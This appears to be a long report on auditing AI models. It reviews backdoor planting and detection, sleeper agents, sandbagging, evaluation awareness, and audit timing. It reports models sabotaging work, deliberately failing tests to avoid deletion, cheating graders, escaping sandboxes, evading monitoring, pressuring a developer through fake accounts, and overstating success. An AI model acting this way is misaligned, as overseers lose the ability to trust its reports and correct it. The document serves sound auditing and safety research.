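The agent often failed to use good evidence. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. When given the Petri summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions and often pursued suspicions it had picked up from the summaries. Models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they did not have. In one case, the model's hidden habit was to write programs that simply returned the tests' expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the "tool-to-agent gap". White-box access may therefore add little to an audit unless the auditors know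 how to use it.

Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a developer would soon stop listening to a real auditor who reported nine false suspicions along with a true one. Every model in AuditBench also has something to find, so the benchmark's success rates do not account for false alarms on models with nothing to find. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better.

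In January 2026, Anthropic tested for false accusations in a blind game based on its own pre-release audit (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who normally works on these audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

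The researcher identified all five correctly. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, including some in which the model said outright that it meant to sabotage Anthropic, but these got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An auditor who receives only a summary of a developer's automated tests could miss the same kind of evidence.

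Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The auditor also worked at Anthropic, and the sabotage appeared mainly in Anthropic's internal tasks. An outside auditor might have found it harder to write convincing versions of those tasks. Black-box access can fail outright when a model hides its behaviour, as it did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where the target models deliberately underperformed.

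### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

Concern about planted triggers became prominent in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models that were helpful in testing but turned harmful when the context suggested real use. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains, the trigger could be as innocent as the current year in the model's instructions. Hubinger's group then gave the models ordinary safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger better. A developer who no longer saw the bad behaviour might therefore wrongly conclude that training had removed it.

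Researchers have since made progress on detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple probes of the activations could detect when such a model was about to behave harmfully, with an AUROC above 0.99. Building the probes did not require knowing the trigger. But such a probe responds only when the trigger is present, so it could detect the behaviour during real use and still show nothing to an auditor who never supplied the trigger. It may also fail on models trained to conceal, and the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested did badly on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

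Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to recover the trigger itself. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor, and the scanner gets them to leak those examples. It flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/*n* rule. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak signs of it when they planted a backdoor of their own (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

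Their alternative doesn't require the auditor to guess the trigger or the behaviour. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests but not the hidden behaviour, because none of the prompts trigger it. The auditor then runs the copy and the suspect model on a wider range of prompts and looks for the prompts where their activations differ most.

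One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The activations differed most on gushing prompts but also differed somewhat on other prompts about the books, so an auditor could narrow the search without guessing the exact trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by these differences and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the trigger came first. On their better measure, the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. A reconstruction of one of the 2024 sleeper agents scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. Its trigger was the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars, which resembles little in ordinary language.

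The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training a model to keep its activations close to the public model's, but could not do so without weakening the backdoor. The test was not entirely blind. The AI model that wrote the prompts did not know about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them.

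An auditor with outside-the-box access can look for the planted examples in the training data. In the secret-loyalty study, an AI model that read random samples of the data could pick out harmful examples even when they made up about 3 per cent of it, although it became less precise as they became rarer. But an attacker may need far fewer examples. The study cites research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a collection of 250 million documents, that is one in a million, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one.

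### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods rely on the person who planted the backdoor leaving some trace. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a skilled attacker can plant a backdoor without leaving a trace that anybody can find in practice. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

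They gave two constructions. One uses digital signatures, which are codes that prove who wrote a message. A signature is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the owner's secret key. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check approves the loan, and otherwise the original classifier decides as usual. If only one 256-bit signature fits each message, a random guess has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right.

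An auditor with black-box access therefore cannot find any application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as does most of modern cryptography. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. But an auditor who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check, since this construction does not hide it.

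The other construction withstands even white-box access, for certain simple networks. These networks classify an input *x* by the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

where the trainer draws the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and learns only the weights *w*ᵢ from data. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers so that adding a secret vector to *x* shifts each angle by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the verdict. The trainer follows the official procedure on the official data and tampers with nothing but the random numbers. To distinguish them from honest ones, an auditor would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for another simple type of network, based on a different hard problem.

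"Undetectable" here means undetectable by any algorithm whose running time stays practical as the network grows. The white-box result covers networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random. Training a language model repeatedly adjusts the weights in every layer, and Goldwasser's group left open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random weights could survive that. They did show that the signature backdoor can survive further training, because anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

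An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if such examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, both attacker and defender succeeded when the secret rule for the trigger was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

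The theorem gives auditors limited reassurance because it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples of triggers, and an auditor facing a dormant backdoor usually has none. It also assumes that the attacker influences the model only through the labels of the training examples, whereas a dishonest developer can edit the weights directly. Draguns and colleagues had already planted a cryptographic backdoor this way in 2024.

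A third-party auditor who suspects the developer itself therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by testing the finished model, however good the access. The auditor would have to verify how the developer trained it, including where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser's group suggested such verification, and a way to disarm a backdoor without finding it by adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This defence works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to need a larger change.

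These proofs cover backdoors that someone plants on purpose. They do not imply that an objective that arises by accident in training would be equally well hidden.

### Planted and natural behaviour

Auditors mostly worry about behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results from auditing games vary with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

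Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Researchers usually add them through brief training on a single theme, which tends to change a small, recognisable part of the model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted objectives such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse. It compared the model with others that lacked the objective and ranked the right feature first in all six paired runs. The text that typically activated this feature mentioned the mousse. An objective that built up gradually over months of varied training might not have such a clear feature.

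Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models readily confessed to theirs until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, and a model with a natural flaw may have had no such training. But developers cannot count on that, because a model rewarded for seeming well behaved may learn to conceal a flaw without anyone intending it.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained with many different recipes, since nobody knows which recipe produces models that best resemble future frontier models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* recommends building test models through a process that could plausibly occur in real training, so that their internals are more likely to resemble those of future frontier models.

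In August 2026, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 tasks that let the model cheat the grading or had already led models to cheat. *Agents and AI Security* (2026), from the research group MINT, reports that in simulated tests the model then attempted to escape its sandbox, tampered with its reward and evaded monitoring. Nobody had shown it examples of sabotage to imitate. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that audits can miss misaligned behaviour.

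Auditors can also look for natural behaviours directly. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) put Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in 2 to 3 per cent of runs, often because they were too eager to reach a goal. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour. They warn that such behaviours have become harder to find as models improve, and are often discovered only after wide use. These searches avoid the problem of artificial targets, but nobody knows how many behaviours they missed, which is the problem auditing games were meant to solve.

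Kane's group tried one method on both kinds. They trained a small part of a model on a few hundred examples of a suspected behaviour and measured how readily the model picked it up. A model that already has the tendency should need less training to show it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built on, using examples that only resembled the planted behaviour.

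Kane and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring behaviour, using an open model from the Qwen family that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Chowdhury's search had found prompts that produced these false claims, but none that made the model respond angrily or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the model's adjustable parameters on examples of each of the three behaviours. This produced 64 per cent of the effect of full training for the false claims, but no effect for the anger or drug recommendations.

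The method worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, which is better evidence than another success on a planted one. However, it needs fine-tuning access, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. It also does not show what triggers the behaviour. The auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, because someone who had never thought of false claims about running code would not have prepared the examples.

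## Models that behave differently when they are tested

Auditors use tests to predict how a model will behave in use. These predictions are less reliable if the model can tell when it is being tested, because it may behave well only then. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars detected official tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, but a language model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it.

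### Recognising, reacting and underperforming

A model shows evaluation awareness when it identifies a situation as a test, rightly or wrongly. This distorts an audit's results only if the model changes its behaviour in response, for example by obeying a rule it would otherwise ignore. A model may instead write in its reasoning that a task looks artificial and then do exactly what it would have done for a customer.

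Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which hides what a model can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note that threatened high-scoring models with deletion. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

How far recognition distorts an audit depends on how well the model tells tests from use and on how much its suspicion changes what it does. Let *T* be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and *U* the share of real uses in which it does. Let *a* be its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects a test, and *b* its rate when it does not. If tests and use are otherwise alike, then

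misbehaviour in use − misbehaviour in tests = (*T* − *U*) × (*b* − *a*)

A hypothetical model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real uses. It misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when suspicious and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. It therefore misbehaves in about 1.2 per cent of tests and 4.6 per cent of real uses, so an audit would understate the problem by a factor of about four. The audit would be accurate if the model suspected a test just as often in real use, or if suspicion did not change its behaviour. If suspicion made the model behave worse, the audit would overstate the problem.

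### How often models recognise a test

Some of the first measurements were of a model's internals. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and found that the probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, so those tests must have differed from real use in ways that the model's activations reflected. This did not show that the model used the difference.

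Testers can also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the outside auditor Apollo, put the figure at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, and at 20.6 per cent for a later experimental model. Apollo received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026. According to Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), partly because the model was aware of being tested.

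Reported rates of test awareness kept rising during 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the share was highest in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

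For its more recent models, Anthropic has used an automated investigator that reads the model's internals alongside each transcript. A judge then scores the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internals connect the idea of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more: 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

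UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the highest figure. In one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

These numbers come from different tests and do not form one series. A model that only mentions the possibility of a test counts towards some of them but not others. The rise from 32 to 43 per cent is the best evidence of a trend among recent models because Anthropic used the same scale throughout, but it is much smaller than a rise from 1 to 96 per cent.

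### What the 96 per cent figure leaves open

In the formula, AISI's figure estimates only *T*. A model that voiced the same suspicion in 96 per cent of its conversations with customers could not tell tests from use at all. Considering that something might be a test is also weaker than believing it is one, and the figure doesn't show whether the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

One way to check whether a model behaves differently when tested is to tell it that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a "honeypot", a task designed to tempt a model to cheat, and added a line stating that the task belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The line reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took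 a couple of days and covered only one honeypot and one added line. peralice chose that line as the most "telling" change from an earlier post.

Across a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively thinks it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. An auditor who used only honeypots would have reported a threefold improvement that customers might not notice.

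By contrast, the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that agents did worse in tests than in comparable real use when they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle that called for care during a long task. This was true of all six models, and the gap was largest for those that most often misidentified what the test was for. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming an objective for the evaluation moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that objective was right or wrong.

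The two experiments may be compatible. The line that peralice added both announced a test and named behaviour as what was being measured. A model's belief about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test, and counting how often a model voices suspicion doesn't capture this. Recognising a test can also distort ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which recognising a web-research benchmark affected the model's answers.

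A model can behave well in a test because it is better trained or because it recognises the test, and auditors cannot tell which without evidence of how recognition affects its behaviour. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that it was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. Repeating the same test cannot settle this, because the models would behave well in it under either explanation. AISI had the same difficulty with the earlier models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but AISI could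 not rule out that this was because they knew they were being tested.

Developers could help by publishing how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives neither the direction nor the size of this effect, even though the 43 per cent figure supposedly counts cases in which the model's awareness of a test affected a choice it made.

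### An auditing game on sandbagging

Undetected sandbagging does the most damage to early warning, because a trend line drawn through deliberately low scores makes the danger look further away than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published by AISI with colleagues at FAR.AI and Anthropic in December 2025, tested how well auditors could detect sandbagging.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and a set of tests in reasoning, programming, hacking, science and noughts and crosses. It trained two of the models to perform below their ability unless the input contained a password. To show that the ability was there, each of the two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. A blue team of similar size, which did not have the password, had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

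The red team named its models after trees. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated a much smaller Llama model on many of the tests. Oak did so only on the hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but two had quirks meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic. Yew was the smaller Llama model with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

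In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try out prompts and probe activations. It classified only Oak correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three harmless models, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The percentages may exaggerate the team's confidence, because the rules rewarded high ones.

Transcripts misled the team about both guilty and harmless models. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weak model because it had learned them from one. Harmless models looked suspicious to people who expected to find guilty ones. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent on the science questions, since a score so close to half might be deliberate. The team also distrusted Yew's answers, although they were the same as those of the small model the team was using as its trusted reference.

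Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried sixteen sets of instructions, including irrelevant text such as Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagging model's score would jump, but harmless models often improved just as much. An eight-point increase on the hacking challenges helped the team flag Oak, but several other increases were false alarms.

The deception probes would have been more useful if the team had trusted them. They came from simple examples of honest and dishonest statements, and they gave Cedar high scores across many tests. But they also responded to double negatives, which produced false alarms for Baobab, and they did not work on Oak.

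In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test it tried, the team trained the model on one correct worked example from a stronger model and measured how far the score rose. Cedar's scores rose most on the tests where it had been holding back, and the team now identified it with confidence. The team also cleared Maple, but it had no time to try the method on the hacking challenges and did not flag Oak. Its final tally was two out of five. Later analysis showed that one worked example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

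Even this method raised false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team continued to accuse it wrongly, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100 per cent because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the winning game. Training on one test and measuring on another revealed Cedar's broad underperformance but did not help detect a model that, like Oak, underperformed on one kind of task. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either sandbagger.

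Training on the single worked example restored the hidden performance of both sandbaggers, even though it could not reliably separate them from harmless models. That may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do. The auditor can train the model, report the higher score and leave open whether it was holding back. If a harmless model improves after one example, the higher score is still useful, because a customer could bring out the same ability. But this method requires fine-tuning access and a correct example, and such an example may not exist for tasks at the limit of what anyone can do. The auditor also doesn't learn whether the model hid the ability on purpose, which matters because a model that does this deserves suspicion in other respects.

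The game was too small to establish a detection rate, with one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial round. In the trial, where the harmless models had no odd habits, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The red team had also trained its models directly to underperform. A model that chose to sandbag by reasoning about its situation might be easier to catch if its reasoning were visible, or harder if it adapted to the auditor's methods.

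### Making tests more realistic

A model that cannot tell a test from real use has no basis for behaving differently when tested. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, did little better than chance when asked to distinguish simulated programming sessions from records of real ones. The later figures for Mythos 5.2 suggest that tests need to keep improving as models do.

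Auditors also cannot easily tell when a test is realistic enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that any measure of whether a model recognizes a test, including a probe or a count of suspicious remarks, needs to be checked against data from real deployment. An auditor with only test data might find no sign of suspicion in a model but not know whether that sign would appear if the model were suspicious.

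A model may not take a situation as real even when it is realistic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other developers produced similar results.

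Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A model that attacks people it believes are simulated may also attack real people it mistakes for simulated ones. Auditors should trust good behaviour less, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may stop when it no longer suspects one.

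Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose the reverse approach of making real use look more like a test. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure of being unobserved would then have fewer chances to do so. In the formula, this raises *U* towards *T*. But in the July incident, the belief that people were simulated accompanied attacks on them. Until researchers know whether suspicion of being tested makes a given model behave better or worse, increasing that suspicion could do harm.

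### Comparing tests with real use

Auditors can measure the gap directly from records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. These records come from people who were not trying to test anything, and an outsider can sometimes obtain them without the developer's help. In the Transluce study *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring each occurred in around 2 per cent of sessions. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it could not convert.

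A new model has no records of real use yet, so OpenAI tests it on old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with a recent model, removes personal details, and has the new model continue from the same openings. Graders then look for misbehaviour in what it writes. The openings contain fewer of the clues that reveal an artificial test because customers wrote them.

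An outside auditor usually lacks these private conversations and might use public ones instead. OpenAI tested this approach by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with five of its models and grading the results for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. It cautioned that people's use of AI has changed a great deal in a few years, so old conversations may not bring out current failures. Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the files, tools and websites have to respond as they would in real use. Both records and replays can also miss rare failures unless they cover a very large number of conversations.

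### Reading the model's reasoning

Outside evaluators mostly detect test awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, when the developer lets them see it. Apollo Research (2026) notes that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in their chains of thought about being in a test. An auditor can roughly estimate *a* and *b* by comparing the runs in which a model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not. This comparison can mislead because the most tempting scenarios may also look the most like tests.

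When a model's chain of thought does not mention being tested, it is harder to tell whether the model is aware of the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites behaviour by Claude Mythos Preview that reflected awareness of a test, although its chain of thought showed no sign of it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes this among its limitations: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

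Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model that AISI tested had got beyond about six minutes. A model that can do this could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but the experiment does not show that models use this ability to hide their suspicions.

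OpenAI tries to preserve the value of its models' written reasoning by avoiding strong training pressure on it, and reports in its model documentation how informative the reasoning remains. This matters to auditors because a model penalised for mentioning tests might stop mentioning them but still recognise them.

### Reducing awareness from the inside

An auditor with white-box access can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers identified features in the model's activations that had become more prominent during alignment training, several of which were associated with fake or suspicious content. They then weakened some of these features while testing the model. In one case Hobbhahn describes, the model voiced awareness of being tested much less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn also reports that strengthening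 this awareness reduces covert misbehaviour.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between runs where the model suspected a test and runs where it didn't, because the researchers directly changed the model's awareness of being tested and kept the task the same. It suggests that recognising the test reduced the model's misbehaviour, and that its ordinary test results were too favourable.

But a feature that responds to suspicious content may help a model notice fraudulent emails or dangerous customer requests as well as tests. Weakening it could then cause misbehaviour that would never occur in real use, where the feature would be active. An auditor can check for this by weakening unrelated features by the same amount and by testing whether the altered model still does ordinary work well. The auditor also needs evidence that the model no longer recognises tests, since it may still do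 so after it stops mentioning them.

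## How often to audit and what changes in between

An audit's findings apply to the system the auditors tested. The developer may later change that system, or users may find new uses for it, and people outside the company might not learn of a new fault until the next audit ends.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose an audit begins every *T* months and takes *d* months to complete and publish. If a fault arises at a random moment between two audits, half an interval passes on average before the next one begins, so

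average delay = *T*/2 + *d*

An annual audit that takes three months reports a fault, on average, about nine months after it arises, and 15 months after in the worst case. Quarterly audits would cut the average to four and a half months, and monthly audits to three and a half. With monthly audits, nearly all the delay is the auditors' working time, so faster reporting would help more than extra audits.

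The formula assumes that the first audit after the fault arises will find it. If each audit has only a probability *s* of finding it, the auditors miss it (1 − *s*)/*s* times on average, and every miss costs another interval:

average delay = *T*/2 + *d* + *T*(1 − *s*)/*s*

If each annual audit has a 50% chance of detecting a fault, the average delay rises from nine months to 21. That estimate is optimistic if the auditors repeat the same tests every year, because they may miss the same fault each time.

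If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in nine. Companies can also release and replace models in much less than nine months. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, Google would release about 22 more in nine months. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon also replaced the earlier Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app. An audit of the app that began in October might have described a model that the app no longer used when the report came out.

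### What changes after an audit

The most obvious change is new weights, which do not always come with a new name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT.

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. It can rewrite the system instructions (the hidden text that sets out how the model should behave in a particular product), give the model new tools, or loosen a filter that annoys customers. The serving software, which runs the model on the company's computers, changes too. Some providers quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely to save money, and this alters some of its answers.

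People can find new ways to use a model after an audit, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Someone may publish a new jailbreak or work out a better way to prompt the model, as researchers did with GPT-3 many months after its release. Auditors can learn how the model responds to these new methods only by testing it again.

### How earlier faults came to light

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company had combined several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

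An outside auditor who ran OpenAI's own tests before the release would probably have approved the update. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, and the company released it anyway. An auditor who could read the testers' comments would have had a reason to look further.

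In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributes the posts to an update that brought back a set of old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports the company's statement that the update was "independent of the underlying language model" and that feedback from X users helped identify the problem. An auditor who tested only the language model would have missed the problem, even during those 16 hours.

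Anthropic's faults that summer lasted longer. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explains that from 5 August some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Two more faults followed in late August, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the public explanation to 17 September, 43 days after the first fault arose.

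A scheduled audit would probably have missed the routing fault in its first weeks, because the fault then affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. If it cut the share of correct answers on those requests from 80 to 40 per cent, an auditor who put 1,000 questions to the live service would expect the overall score to fall by 0.3 percentage points, well within the standard error of about 1.3 points. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of requests, and the expected drop would have been an obvious 6.4 points. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so an auditor with a single account could have had most of their requests misrouted, or none. An auditor who tested a separate copy of the model would have seen no fault, because nothing was wrong with the weights.

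Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. Anthropic had found no harm from that instruction in several weeks of internal testing, but when it later ran a broader set of tests, scores on one were 3 per cent lower. It had reversed all three changes by 20 April. The API, the service through which other companies' software uses the model, was unaffected, so an auditor testing through it would have missed all three problems. To find the bug, an auditor would have had to use Claude Code itself, leave a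 session idle for more than an hour and then resume it.

The table shows how likely a scheduled test is to even coincide with faults like these if it runs at one random moment each year or quarter.

| Fault | Time live | Yearly test | Quarterly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions | 16 hours | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 5 days | 1% | 5% |
| Claude Code's memory bug | 15 days | 4% | 16% |
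| Anthropic's routing fault | 30 days | 8% | 33% |

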